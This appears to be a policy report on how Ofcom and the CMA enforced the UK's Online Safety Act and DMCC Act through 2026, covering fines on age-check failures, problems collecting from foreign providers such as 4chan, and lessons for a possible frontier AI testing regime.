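# How Ofcom and the CMA have enforced the UK's new digital laws, and what it suggests for frontier AI testing

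## What powers did the two Acts give Ofcom and the CMA?

Ofcom (the Office of Communications) is the UK's communications regulator and, since 2023, its online safety regulator. It enforces the *Online Safety Act 2023*, which requires online services to assess and reduce risks to UK users from illegal content and, for children, harmful content. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is the UK's main competition and consumer enforcement body. The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* (the DMCC Act) lets it fine firms directly for breaking consumer law and set rules for the most powerful technology firms. The main duties and powers took effect in stages during 2025, so by early December 2026 there were just under two years of enforcement to examine.

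The UK does not yet have a frontier AI testing regime, meaning a law that obliges developers to submit their most capable AI models for official testing. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests these models, relies on access that developers grant voluntarily. If Parliament passed such a law, Ofcom and the CMA's short record would be relevant because the enforcer would start roughly where they did, with untried powers over large, mostly foreign technology companies that hold much of the evidence.

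### The Online Safety Act

The Act covers services where users can come across content posted by other users, search engines, and sites that publish pornography themselves. With some exemptions, a user-to-user or search service falls within it if it "has links with the United Kingdom". According to Ofcom's *Online Safety Enforcement Guidance* (2024), in practice this means that the service has a significant number of UK users or is aimed at the UK market. The location of the company's offices does not matter. In *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* (2026), Ofcom put the number of companies it regulates at over 100,000. Because the test depends on UK users, a service can try to avoid the Act by geoblocking, which means refusing visitors whose internet address appears to be in the UK.

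The Act became law on 26 October 2023, but its duties took effect in phases. The illegal-content duties began in March 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *Key online safety measures and status* (2025), and the children's safety duties followed in July 2025. Services must assess their risks, act on what they find, keep records and handle complaints. Pornography sites and some other services must also use age checks that reliably establish whether a user is an adult, which Ofcom calls "highly effective age assurance".

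These duties concern a platform's systems, so one illegal post does not put it in breach, and Ofcom would be unlikely to act on a single harmful item alone. Ofcom has to show that the company's risk assessment was poor, or that its moderation or age checks were inadequate, and much of the evidence is in the company's own files.

### The two parts of the DMCC Act

Two parts of the DMCC Act matter here, and they work quite differently.

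The consumer part of the DMCC Act came into force on 6 April 2025. The CMA's *Direct consumer enforcement guidance* (2025) explains that, before then, the CMA could investigate a firm that misled its customers, but only a court could decide that the firm had broken consumer law, and the old procedure did not allow fines. The CMA can now make the finding and impose the fine itself. It can also still go to court, where fines are now available too. If conduct began before 6 April 2025 and continued afterwards, the CMA can fine only the later part, which limited the fines in its early cases. The Act's reach is again wide, covering any trader that directs its activities "by any means" to consumers in the UK, wherever it carries them out.

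The digital markets part of the DMCC Act has been in force since 1 January 2025. It lets the CMA impose conduct requirements, which are binding rules for a single firm, but only after the CMA has designated that firm as having strategic market status. To be designated, a firm must have substantial and entrenched power, and a position of strategic significance, in a digital activity linked to the UK. Its turnover must also exceed £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. A firm that breaks a conduct requirement can be fined up to 10% of its group's worldwide turnover, and the same ceiling applies to some other breaches under this part, such as going back on a legally binding commitment to the CMA. Anyone who suffers loss because a firm breaks a conduct requirement can also sue for damages under the Act.

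### How a case runs

An Online Safety Act case and a consumer case follow much the same path. Both start when the regulator suspects a breach. Ofcom's suspicions come from complaints, whistleblowers, the press, other agencies and its own monitoring. It initially assesses whether the evidence merits an investigation and whether the issue is a priority, given the harm, the strategic value of acting and the staff needed. Ofcom accepts that it cannot pursue everything. The CMA makes a similar choice under its own prioritisation principles.

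Many matters stop at this point because the company promises to change. Ofcom lists these commitments among its "non-statutory tools", so they are not legally binding. If a company breaks one, Ofcom's remedy is to reconsider whether to open an investigation. The CMA's equivalent in consumer cases, an undertaking, is legally binding. A firm that gives one does not admit wrongdoing or pay a fine, but the CMA can fine it for breaching the undertaking.

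Either regulator can send an information notice, a legally binding demand for specified information by a deadline, even before opening an investigation. The law firm Ashurst, in *Lessons from the first year of the new consumer enforcement regime*, warns businesses that a CMA notice may therefore arrive unexpectedly. Ofcom's notices can cover information held outside the UK and information the recipient would have to generate. Ofcom can also send notices to third parties and require a service to name a senior manager responsible for the response. If written information is not enough, Ofcom can summon staff for interview, even from abroad, commission an independent expert's report, or send inspectors.

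The next stage is a formal investigation, which the CMA can open only if it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach. This is the lowest of three tests that another law firm, CMS, sets out in *Judge, Jury and Executioner*. Ofcom and the CMA both normally name the company at this stage, well before reaching a decision. Once Ofcom has opened a case, the company is legally required to co-operate fully, and failing to do so is a separate breach.

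If the evidence holds up, the regulator issues a provisional decision that the company broke the law. The test at this stage is "reasonable grounds to believe". Ofcom calls the decision a provisional notice of contravention, and the CMA calls it a provisional infringement notice. It gives the regulator's reasons, any fine it proposes and the steps it wants the company to take. Under Schedule 13 of the Online Safety Act, Ofcom's final fine for that company cannot exceed the proposed one, except in some cases of joint liability.

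The company can then reply in writing and at a hearing. Ofcom typically allows at least 20 working days for the written reply and aims to hold the hearing 10 to 20 working days after that deadline. It may move faster if an unanswered information notice is delaying an investigation or a continuing breach is causing serious harm. In CMA cases, companies typically have one to one and a half months to reply, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. A contested case therefore involves a couple of months of procedure after the regulator's provisional decision.

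The final decision (Ofcom's "confirmation decision", the CMA's "final infringement notice") is the binding finding, with any fine and orders. To make it, the regulator must be "satisfied" that the breach happened. At Ofcom, the decision is made by a senior official who took no part in the investigation. Ofcom can order a service to take specific steps and can attach a daily penalty, a further fine that grows each day until the company complies or the fine reaches a set limit. In a consumer case, the CMA's fine for the breach itself must be a fixed sum, and it can impose daily penalties only on a firm that disobeys an order, breaks an undertaking or doesn't answer an information notice. But it can also order redress, such as refunds or compensation for the firm's customers.

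A company can shorten the process by settling. In a CMA settlement, the company admits the breach, gives up its right to appeal and accepts a reduced fine. The discount is up to 40% before the provisional decision and up to 25% after it, according to the CMA's summary *How the CMA uses its direct consumer enforcement powers* (2025). Ofcom has a similar procedure with smaller discounts of up to 30% before the provisional decision, 20% after it and 10% once the company has sent its written reply.

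Both regulators have last-resort powers against a company that will not stop breaking the rules. Ofcom can ask a court for business disruption measures. These orders, which have limits, make payment firms, advertisers or internet providers cut off or block a service in the UK. The CMA's nearest equivalent applies in consumer cases and does not need a court. The CMA can order a firm, or a third party with UK links, to take down content or restrict access to a website, but only if nothing else would fully work and the order is necessary to avoid serious harm to consumers.

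The regimes differ most on appeals. A company that challenges an Ofcom decision goes to the Upper Tribunal, which applies the principles of judicial review. Broadly, it asks whether Ofcom acted lawfully and rationally, not whether it would have reached the same decision itself. The Tribunal Procedure Committee did not settle how costs would work until August 2026, in its *Reply to Consultation on possible amendments to the Tribunal Procedure (Upper Tribunal) Rules* (2026). Ofcom had wanted the winner to recover its costs. The committee refused because Ofcom can cover its litigation through the fees it charges the industry. A company that loses will therefore normally not have to pay Ofcom's costs unless it behaved unreasonably, which makes appealing cheaper.

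In a consumer case, the firm has 60 days to appeal to the High Court (in Scotland, the Court of Session), and it can argue that the CMA got the facts wrong or that the fine is unreasonable. It does not have to pay the fine or any compensation until the appeal is over. Challenges to most digital markets decisions go to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which applies judicial review principles. The decision stays in force during the challenge unless the Tribunal directs otherwise. Digital markets fines have a separate appeal procedure.

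### The maximum penalties

The table gives the legal ceilings. "Turnover" in the CMA rows means worldwide turnover.

| Breach | Ceiling on a fixed fine | Ceiling on a daily penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **Ofcom:** breach of the Online Safety Act by a service, including an unanswered information notice | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | No separate ceiling: fixed fine and daily penalty in one decision share the same limit |
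| **CMA:** breach of consumer law | £300,000 or 10% of turnover, whichever is greater | None available |
| **CMA:** broken undertaking or order in a consumer case | £150,000 or 5% of turnover, whichever is greater | £15,000 or 5% of daily turnover, whichever is greater |
| **CMA:** unanswered information notice in a consumer case | £30,000 or 1% of turnover, whichever is greater | £15,000 or 5% of daily turnover, whichever is greater |
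| **CMA:** breach of a conduct requirement | 10% of group turnover | None available |
| **CMA:** unanswered information notice under the digital markets regime | 1% of group turnover | 5% of daily group turnover |

Ofcom can fine a firm up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying revenue, whichever is greater. If all revenue counts, a firm with annual revenue of £100 million faces a maximum fine of £18 million, or 18% of its revenue, while a firm with £10 billion faces a maximum of £1 billion. The £18 million maximum applies to any firm with revenue below £180 million, so among these firms, the smaller the firm, the larger the maximum fine as a share of revenue. For a breach of consumer law, the CMA can fine the two firms up to £10 million and £1 billion respectively. It can also fine the larger firm up to £1 billion for breaching a conduct requirement, but only if the firm's UK turnover is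 high enough for the CMA to designate it. The smaller firm's revenue is too low for designation.

Ofcom can fine a firm much more for ignoring an information notice than the CMA can in a consumer case. For the larger firm, Ofcom's maximum is still £1 billion. The CMA's is a fixed fine of £100 million plus a daily penalty of up to about £1.37 million, which would take about 657 days to bring the total to £1 billion. For the smaller firm, Ofcom's maximum is £18 million, while the CMA's is £1 million plus £15,000 a day. On paper, Ofcom's model looks stronger for a regulator whose work depends entirely on getting information from companies.

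Assuming that all revenue counts can overstate Ofcom's maximum fine. Its 10% applies to qualifying worldwide revenue, which covers only global revenue from the relevant parts of regulated services (SCL, *Ofcom publishes approach for setting fees and maximum penalties*, 2025). If the £10 billion firm earned £2 billion from its social network and the rest from hardware, Ofcom's ceiling would fall to £200 million, while the CMA's would stay at £1 billion. Ofcom can widen the base somewhat by holding a parent or sister company jointly liable, in which case the 10% applies to the whole group's qualifying revenue. Ofcom gives two reasons for doing this that matter with foreign firms: the service's own revenue may be too small for a fine to deter, and a related company in the UK may be easier to pursue than a provider overseas.

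These are all upper limits. An Online Safety Act fine must also be appropriate and proportionate to the breach, and actual fines depend on penalty guidelines that leave both regulators considerable discretion.

Individuals face much smaller fines. Under the digital markets regime, the CMA can fine a named senior manager up to £30,000, plus £15,000 a day, for failing without reasonable excuse to prevent the firm from breaching an information notice. Destroying or falsifying the requested information is a crime that carries up to two years in prison. For acts done abroad, however, the offence under the DMCC Act applies only to UK nationals, people who habitually live in the UK and companies incorporated there. An American executive who lived in California and destroyed the documents there would not commit the offence, and the CMA could only impose fines.

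## Whom has Ofcom fined, and how does it set the amount?

By 6 October 2026, Ofcom had issued 31 fines to 11 providers under the Online Safety Act, worth over £7 million in total. Ofcom's head of online safety gave these figures in a letter to a House of Lords committee (Griffiths, 2026). Fines on pornography sites that let in UK visitors without effective age checks make up most of the total. Ofcom had not fined any of the largest social media platforms.

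The table lists the fixed fines Ofcom had announced by that date. Most of the amounts come from Ofcom's *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025), a log Ofcom updates as its cases progress.

| Provider | Service | Date | No effective age checks | Unanswered information notice | Other breaches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan | Message board | Oct 2025, Mar 2026 | £450,000 | £20,000 | £70,000 | £540,000 |
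| Itai Tech | AI "nudification" site | Nov 2025 | £50,000 | £5,000 | – | £55,000 |
| AVS Group | 18 pornography sites | Dec 2025 | £1,000,000 | £50,000 | – | £1,050,000 |
| Provider of Im.ge | File-sharing | Dec 2025 | – | £20,000 | – | £20,000 |
| Kick Online Entertainment | One pornography site | Feb 2026 | £800,000 | £30,000 | – | £830,000 |
| 8579 LLC | Four pornography sites | Feb 2026 | £1,350,000 | £50,000 | – | £1,400,000 |
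| Unnamed provider | Suicide discussion forum | Spring 2026 | – | – | £950,000 | £950,000 |
| Youngtek Solutions | Four pornography sites | May 2026 | £500,000 | £100,000 | – | £600,000 |
| First Time Videos | Two pornography sites | June 2026 | £80,000 | – | – | £80,000 |
| Provider of Fapello | One pornography site | July 2026 | £600,000 | £30,000 | – | £630,000 |
| Provider of Xgroovy | One pornography site | Sept 2026 | £700,000 | £30,000 | – | £730,000 |
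| **Total** | | | **£5,530,000** | **£335,000** | **£1,020,000** | **£6,885,000** |

Ofcom's £70,000 fine against 4chan for other breaches consists of £50,000 for failing to assess the risk of illegal content and £20,000 for a gap in its terms of service, according to SCL's *Ofcom fines 4chan £450,000 for not protecting children*. Ofcom fined the suicide forum for breaching its duties on illegal content.

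The table covers all 11 providers but only 21 of the 31 fines. The other ten are probably daily penalties, because Ofcom confirms each of these as a separate sum once it stops growing. One of AVS's ran at £300 a day for the maximum 60 days, after which Ofcom confirmed a total of £18,000, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into AVS Group Ltd's compliance*. An earlier count has a similar gap. In March 2026 Ofcom counted 16 fines on six companies, worth nearly £4 million, but by then it had issued only 13 fixed fines, totalling £3.895 million. The ten missing fines would need to total only a little over £115,000 to take the overall sum past £7 million, and AVS's two daily penalties alone could have reached about £118,000.

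Nearly all of these providers are foreign or hard to locate. Ofcom's August 2026 reply to a *Freedom of Information request* (2026) covered nine companies that were based outside the UK or did not state a base. Their fines totalled £6.1 million before daily penalties. These figures match the table exactly if Ofcom left out Itai Tech and the later Xgroovy fine but counted Fapello's, which came a few days after the period in the request. BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks* reported that Itai Tech was on the UK register of companies, although it had recently applied to be struck off.

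Ofcom can identify some of the others only by their websites. Its *Confirmation Decision investigation into the provider of fapello dot com* (2026) fined the operator and ordered it to disclose the full legal name of whoever controls access to the service.

### Why Ofcom started with these services

The 11 providers ran about 35 services, half of them run by AVS. Ofcom has investigated many more services. By October 2025 it had opened 21 investigations into the providers of 69 sites and apps, according to SCL's *Ofcom issues update on Online Safety Act investigations*. By December the count had reached 92 services, according to Newswav's *Porn company fined £1 million for age verification failures* (2025). Ofcom has opened more cases since, including one into Pornhub's age checks (Ofcom, 2026), so the total is now probably above 100.

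Ofcom began its pornography programme in January 2025 by writing to hundreds of providers that publish their own pornography across thousands of sites. Their duty to use age checks took effect that month, and Ofcom asked how they planned to comply. About 40 services initially replied with plans for around 1,300 sites, and most of the largest services confirmed that they were adding age checks or would very soon. Ofcom then opened its first two investigations, into Itai Tech and the studio site Scoreland, because neither seemed to have done anything to comply.

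In April 2025 Ofcom wrote to hundreds more services that host pornography uploaded by users. The duty for these services began on 25 July, and five days later Ofcom opened investigations into five of the providers, including AVS, Kick and 8579. It opened five more in September and another five in November. In those later rounds it chose providers by risk of harm and number of users, particularly sites whose audience had grown sharply since July. In September it also chose providers that had promised age checks but showed none to a visitor from the UK. It fined AVS in December. *Ofcom fines AVS Group GBP 1 million over children's access to pornography* (Antoniou, 2026) called the fine the clearest signal yet that Ofcom had moved from overseeing the sector to actively enforcing the duty.

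File-sharing services were the other early priority. These sites let people upload files and share a link, which makes them useful for distributing child sexual abuse material. Ofcom already had a taskforce for small but risky services. It worked with law enforcement and child protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to find the services most likely to host this material, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by file-sharing and file-storage services* (2025). It then sent those services information notices.

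In a letter to the Lords committee, Griffiths gave the same general reason for starting with smaller services, that they present "specific risks of harm to UK users". Griffiths wrote that much of Ofcom's early enforcement targeted such services, most of them overseas.

One could object that these were easier targets than the platforms where children spend most of their time. I think that's partly right, at least for the age-check cases.

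Anyone who opens a pornography site from the UK can see whether it asks for proof of age, so Ofcom can establish the breach without much help from the company. Eight of the nine providers that Ofcom fined over age checks had failed to answer an information notice properly, but Ofcom could still make its case. Cases about risk assessment or moderation depend much more on the company's own files. Most cases under a frontier AI testing regime would too, so the age-check fines are a weak guide to how that regime would work.

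A regulator struggles to collect money from an obscure company with no UK assets, and only two of the 11 targets had paid by October 2026. When Ofcom announced the AVS fine, the blogger Alec Muffett called it "politically intentionally dramatic" and doubted that the company would pay.

### How Ofcom sets a fine

Slaughter and May's *How does Ofcom set penalties under the OSA* compares Ofcom's first four decisions with its Penalty Guidelines. The guidelines' "central objective" is deterrence. Ofcom then considers:

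- how serious the breach was and how long it lasted
- how much harm it caused
- any financial or other gain to the company
- whether the company took appropriate steps to prevent the breach
- whether it acted deliberately or recklessly, and whether senior managers knew
- its history of breaches
- how far it co-operated with Ofcom
- the fines in earlier cases, which Ofcom may depart from

Ofcom also considers a service's size and turnover, but these don't determine the amount on their own. A small service can be fined a larger share of its revenue than a large one.

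Ofcom does not seem to have a more precise method behind this list. Griffiths told the Lords committee that colleagues had developed "a detailed series of metrics" for working out fines. After someone outside Ofcom asked about the remark, Griffiths clarified that it referred to the published guidelines.

In the Itai Tech decision, Ofcom wrote that higher penalties may be appropriate where a breach exposes children to harmful content, though it would judge each case separately. A small service can also be fined as much as a large one if the risk of harm is serious. Ofcom fined 4chan and Im.ge £20,000 each for not answering information notices, although it estimated from third-party information that 4chan had hundreds of thousands of UK users a month and Im.ge had 855. It treated Im.ge as a serious risk because several child protection organisations had found child sexual abuse material there.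 Seriousness and the risk of harm were also the main reasons for the £950,000 fine in Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum and its compliance with duties*.

The length of a breach affects the fine, but Ofcom doesn't appear to set fines in proportion to it. Ofcom found that Youngtek had no effective age checks from 25 July to 22 September 2025, and that Kick had none from 25 July to 29 December. Youngtek's £500,000 fine works out at about £8,300 a day, and Kick's £800,000 fine at about £5,100. Youngtek ran four sites and Kick ran one, which may explain some of the difference, but the fines aren't proportional to the number of sites either.

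8579's age-check fine was £550,000 higher than Kick's, and several differences between the cases pointed towards a larger fine. Antoniou points out that Kick's case concerned one main service and ended after the company had introduced age checks, while 8579 had several sites and was still in breach on one of them. Ofcom gave 8579 three days to fix that site or face a daily penalty of £1,000.

When Ofcom (2026) fined First Time Videos £80,000, it mentioned the service's size and turnover. Ofcom can't always find out a provider's turnover. *Investigation into the provider of Im.ge and its compliance with duties* (2025) records that the provider failed to supply information that included its qualifying worldwide revenue. Ofcom could still fine it under the £18 million ceiling. That ceiling has hardly mattered in practice, since all 21 fixed fines total about 38% of what Ofcom could have imposed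 on any one of these companies.

A company's history has also had little chance to affect its fine, since only 4chan has received fixed fines in two separate rounds. Earlier cases may become a better guide to the size of new fines, as five of the nine age-check fines now fall between £500,000 and £1 million.

### Why Itai Tech's fine was so much smaller than AVS Group's

Itai Tech and AVS both failed to use effective age checks, but Ofcom fined AVS 20 times as much for this. Different sections of the Act applied because Itai Tech published the material itself and AVS hosted material from users, but Ofcom expects the same result from both kinds of service.

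Itai Tech ran Undress.cc, which offered AI tools that made people in photographs appear naked. Ofcom opened its investigation in May 2025, and the company blocked UK visitors shortly afterwards. It didn't answer an information notice that Ofcom sent in June, but supplied the information after the provisional decision in September. Ofcom said it took the early block into account when setting the £50,000 fine. Slaughter and May thinks the late co-operation probably helped too, even though Ofcom counted the delay against the company.

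AVS did much less. Ofcom opened its investigation on 30 July 2025 and sent an information notice the same day, which AVS did not answer. By the final decision on 3 December, some of AVS's 18 sites still had no effective age checks. Ofcom treated the company's persistent failure to engage as an important aggravating factor. It gave AVS 72 hours to add checks to the remaining sites, with a penalty of £1,000 a day if it didn't, and separately demanded a complete list of the sites AVS operated.

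AVS's fine comes to about £56,000 for each of its 18 sites. This is probably close to Itai Tech's fine only by coincidence, because Kick, Xgroovy and Fapello were each fined between £600,000 and £800,000 over age checks on a single site. Itai Tech's fine was unusually low by comparison.

The early block can't be the whole explanation either. Youngtek's breach ended on 22 September 2025, only 12 days after Ofcom opened its investigation, and it still received a £500,000 fine. Youngtek had also ignored its information notice, but Ofcom fined it a separate £100,000 for that. Size and turnover may explain the remaining difference, as they did at least partly for First Time Videos. A company could tell from these decisions which conduct would raise or lower its fine, but would struggle to estimate the amount.

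### What changed on the services

Of the nine providers that Ofcom fined over age checks, at least five have since changed what UK visitors can see. Kick, Youngtek and Xgroovy added age checks, while Itai Tech and Fapello blocked the UK. The timing varied a lot. Kick acted only after the provisional decision, and Ofcom (2026) announced Xgroovy's age checks and fine together, almost a year after opening the case.

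On 11 February 2026, nine days before its final decision on 8579, Ofcom noticed that the terms of service on four of the company's sites now named another company, Reply Buzzer, as the provider. Ofcom fined 8579 for the period when it had been responsible. On the same day, because of the name change, Ofcom opened a second investigation, into Reply Buzzer, over largely the same sites. Reply Buzzer then failed to answer an information notice.

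Other providers made changes and avoided a fine. Duplanto blocked UK visitors from its site shortly after the July 2025 deadline, and Ofcom later closed the case because it was no longer a priority. Ofcom also closed a case against Trendio, which ran 11 sites, after the company showed that it had taken steps in good faith to comply by the deadline. Ofcom did not decide in either case whether the company had broken the law.

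By March 2026, nearly 80% of the 100 most popular pornography sites in the UK had age checks, according to SCL. It's unclear how much the fines contributed. Many large services had told Ofcom of their plans before it fined anyone, so the new duty and the threat of enforcement probably led to much of the uptake.

In the file-sharing programme, Ofcom has named ten services whose protections concerned it. Three of them, 1Fichier, Gofile and Pixeldrain, engaged with Ofcom and adopted perceptual hash-matching without a formal investigation. This technique turns known abuse images into digital fingerprints and compares new uploads with them. Unlike cryptographic matching, which finds only identical files, it can also catch slightly altered images.

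Ofcom did investigate the other seven. Six of them became unavailable to UK users, and Ofcom closed those cases. At least two of the six, Nippybox and Yolobit, seem to have gone offline more widely. But when one service shuts down, its users can end up on another. Ofcom noticed Pixeldrain because two of the services under investigation were redirecting people to it.

Im.ge is the only one of the seven that Ofcom has fined, and that case is still open. Its provider produced a risk assessment in March 2026, about a year late and only after Ofcom had provisionally found it in breach. Ofcom withdrew that provisional decision because of the new assessment, but considered the assessment inadequate and issued a revised decision in July. It now proposes to use its power to treat the service as though the provider's own assessment had found a high risk of child sexual abuse images.

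### Whether children see less pornography

These counts, most of which come from Ofcom itself, show what services did but not how much pornography children still see. The figure for the top 100 sites also leaves out the many smaller ones. Ofcom decided to prioritise sites whose user numbers rose sharply after July 2025, which suggests that some people moved to services without age checks, though it doesn't show how many of them were children.

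Ofcom has also published survey results for children aged 8 to 17. Among those who had completed an effective age check, 47% had encountered it while trying to reach age-restricted content after the July 2025 deadline, compared with 30% before. This suggests that children were encountering checks more often where the law requires them. The figures don't show whether the checks stopped them, and they leave out children who reached pornography without encountering a check. An independent survey asking children what they had seen before and after the deadline would be a better test, but there doesn't appear to be one yet.

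## What can Ofcom do when a foreign service refuses to comply or pay?

By 6 October 2026, only two of the 11 providers that Ofcom had fined had paid. In the letter to the Lords committee, Griffiths put their payments at £135,000, about 2% of the £7 million or more that Ofcom had imposed. The letter doesn't name the two, and Ofcom says the law generally bars it from disclosing information about a business without that business's consent. But among the fixed fines, only Itai Tech's £55,000 and First Time Videos' £80,000 add up to £135,000, so those two companies almost certainly made the payments.

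They had received the smallest of the age-check fines. Excluding the UK-registered Itai Tech, Ofcom had collected just over 1% of the fines it had imposed on foreign or hard-to-locate providers. A small part of the rest may not have been due yet, because companies must get at least 28 days to pay (Ofcom, 2026) and Ofcom had fined Xgroovy's provider only in September.

### How Ofcom collects a fine

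If a company has assets in the UK, Ofcom usually asks a UK court for a judgment that the company owes the fine. Bailiffs can then seize and sell the company's property to cover the debt. Griffiths calls this "relatively straightforward" and expects larger firms to be more likely to pay in the first place, since they typically have UK assets. This was still untested in October 2026, because Ofcom had not fined any of the largest platforms.

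If a service has no UK assets, enforcement takes more steps, and any of them can fail. Ofcom has to work out who runs the service and where they keep their money, often with help from foreign law enforcement agencies and private specialists. It also needs an identifiable person to serve with court papers. A court in the country where the assets are must then recognise the UK judgment.

Some providers deliberately make the first step difficult, for example by incorporating where the company register asks for little information. Mondaq's *Ofcom fines adult website provider £1 million for not having robust age* reports that the BBC traced the platform behind AVS's sites to an address in Belize that many other companies also use without having offices there. AVS probably knew about its £1 million fine, although the BBC wondered whether it did. Two weeks after the fine, Ofcom's *Enforcing the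 Online Safety Act* (2025) confirmed that AVS had added age checks to all the sites under investigation.

AVS therefore seems to have obeyed Ofcom's order without paying the fine. This makes commercial sense for a company with no UK assets. Ofcom can ask a court to block a site that ignores the order, which could lose the site its UK visitors, but it can't seek a block over an unpaid fine alone.

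Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, gave MPs a count of the outcomes on 20 October 2026. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a summary by the political website Guido Fawkes, which lists nine fines as unpaid, four sites as geoblocked and three as still running unchanged. The last two figures probably cover all 11 providers, not just the nine that hadn't paid, because at least four others (AVS, Kick, Youngtek and Xgroovy) had added age checks. If so, eight of the 11 had complied or left the UK, while two had paid.

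Ofcom prefers to be judged on that kind of result. LBC quoted its director of enforcement, Suzanne Cater, earlier in 2026: "We don't measure success through fines and the amount we recover." That is partly reasonable, since the Act exists to protect users and not to raise money. But fines are mainly meant to deter, and a fine that a company can safely ignore won't deter it much.

Ofcom also seems to have started fining foreign companies without a written plan for collecting the money. In April 2026, six months after it first fined 4chan, Ofcom said it held no risk assessments or strategy documents on whether it could collect from overseas companies with no UK assets. It had taken legal advice on the question but withheld it. By July it had begun work on recovering every overdue fine, but in August it refused to say how many of these efforts had reached court.

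### 4chan's refusal

4chan has been the most open of the fined providers about refusing to comply. It is an American message board where people mostly post anonymously, run by a company registered in Delaware. The site has over 20 million visitors a month, about 7% of them in the UK.

On 14 April 2025 Ofcom sent 4chan an information notice asking for its assessment of the risk of illegal content on the site. 4chan did not reply, and Ofcom opened an investigation on 10 June. 4chan also did not answer a second notice, about the company's worldwide revenue. The table lists the penalties that followed, using figures from Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025). The last column shows how much each daily penalty could add over its maximum of 60 days.

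| Breach | Decision | Fixed fine | Daily penalty | Maximum added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unanswered information notices | 13 Oct 2025 | £20,000 | £100 | £6,000 |
| No effective age checks | 19 Mar 2026 | £450,000 | £500 | £30,000 |
| No adequate risk assessment | 19 Mar 2026 | £50,000 | £200 | £12,000 |
| Gap in terms of service | 19 Mar 2026 | £20,000 | £100 | £6,000 |
| **Total** | | **£540,000** | | **£54,000** |

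The first daily penalty reached its £6,000 limit. The others probably did too, because 4chan still appeared not to have complied in June 2026, according to the law firm RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* (2026). All the daily penalties had stopped growing by 1 June, so after that 4chan could continue its breaches without owing more unless Ofcom made a new decision.

4chan has treated Ofcom's fines as a joke. After the first, its lawyer Preston Byrne replied that Ofcom's "legally void correspondence" would make good bedding for a pet hamster. When Ofcom later sent payment details for the £520,000 it had imposed in March, Byrne replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

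### The lawsuit in Washington

On 27 August 2025, before Ofcom had fined it, 4chan sued Ofcom in the federal court in Washington, D.C. The other plaintiff was Lolcow LLC, a West Virginia company that runs the discussion forum Kiwi Farms. They asked the court for a declaration that Ofcom couldn't enforce the Online Safety Act against them and for two permanent injunctions. According to the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Global Tech, one injunction would have stopped Ofcom from enforcing the Act against the two companies, and the other would have stopped it from sending them further demands except through the US-UK Mutual Legal Assistance Treaty, under which the two countries help each other with criminal investigations.

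*Dear Ofcom, your case is legally void and will make excellent hamster*, a summary by the law firm Katten, sets out the arguments up to January 2026. The forums said that Ofcom's demands violated the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference. They also made claims about unreasonable searches and due process, and relied on Section 230, a US statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Ofcom replied that regulating services used in the UK is an act of a sovereign state, regardless of the US Constitution. It pointed to 4chan's 1.4 million monthly UK users, a figure the site gave to advertisers.

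The dispute over service of documents concerned Ofcom's use of email to send its notices. The forums argued that this bypassed the treaty, so the notices had no legal effect in the United States. They also said that only an American court could decide this. Ofcom argued that the UK courts were the right place for the whole dispute, since the Act lets a company appeal to the Upper Tribunal.

The main question was whether Ofcom had sovereign immunity. Under the US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, people generally can't sue a foreign government or its agencies in American courts, except over commercial activity. The forums said this exception covered Ofcom because Ofcom charges platforms fees. They also argued that only private parties can lawfully moderate content in the United States, so a regulator that demands moderation is acting commercially. Ofcom answered that investigating and penalising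 companies is a core government function.

Judge Rudolph Contreras agreed with Ofcom and dismissed the case on 15 September 2026. He said the forums were trying to "use American courts as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" (quoted in Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). The ruling leaves open whether Ofcom's demands violate the First Amendment and whether Ofcom can collect its fines in the United States.

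Contreras's comments on what would happen if Ofcom tried to collect were much less helpful to Ofcom. 4chan says it has no presence or infrastructure outside the US, so Ofcom would probably have to enforce any judgment through an American court. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes the judge's description of two obstacles to this. American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and the judge cited a 1995 decision refusing to enforce a British judgment on First Amendment grounds. American courts also don't have to enforce penal foreign judgments, meaning those that punish someone.

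Byrne considers the matter finished "for all practical purposes", which goes further than the ruling. The comments weren't necessary to the decision, so they don't bind later courts, and the first obstacle applies only if 4chan's constitutional arguments are correct. The second obstacle may be harder for Ofcom to avoid because it doesn't depend on free speech. A fine for breaking a regulator's rules looks like a penalty in this sense. If American courts treated it as one, they could refuse to enforce fines over age checks, misleading prices or untested AI models for the same reason.

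Dawes came close to accepting this at the October hearing, telling MPs that if foreign courts got in Ofcom's way, there would come a point where "we have to accept that we won't be able to recover that money". Byrne called this an admission of defeat, although Dawes was describing a possible outcome and did not say that Ofcom had given up on 4chan's debt.

Neither side now has much reason to start a case in the other's courts. If Ofcom sued in the United States, 4chan could argue the First Amendment points that the September ruling did not decide. By appealing in the UK, 4chan would be accepting the authority of a legal system that it says has no power over it. The fines will probably stay unpaid unless, for example, 4chan acquires assets in a country that enforces UK judgments.

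4chan's open defiance may not be typical of American companies. Byrne, who campaigns against the Act, says that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four, all of them Byrne's clients, have refused. Those figures presumably leave out companies that never replied.

### Political resistance in the United States

Byrne's larger aim is to change American law, and two bills in Congress would do that. The GRANITE Act is before both the House of Representatives and the Senate, and the HOMEFRONT Act is before the House. Tsai quotes Byrne as saying that either would strip foreign "censors" of their sovereign immunity and let the Americans they target sue them in federal court. Ofcom would then lose the defence it won on in September.

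It's less clear what an American company would gain from winning a lawsuit against Ofcom. Ofcom's money is presumably almost all in Britain, so the company might have as much trouble collecting damages as Ofcom has collecting fines from 4chan. The threat of lawsuits could still make Ofcom more cautious about American services, because it would have to pay to defend each case. Ofcom has refused to disclose what the first lawsuit cost it.

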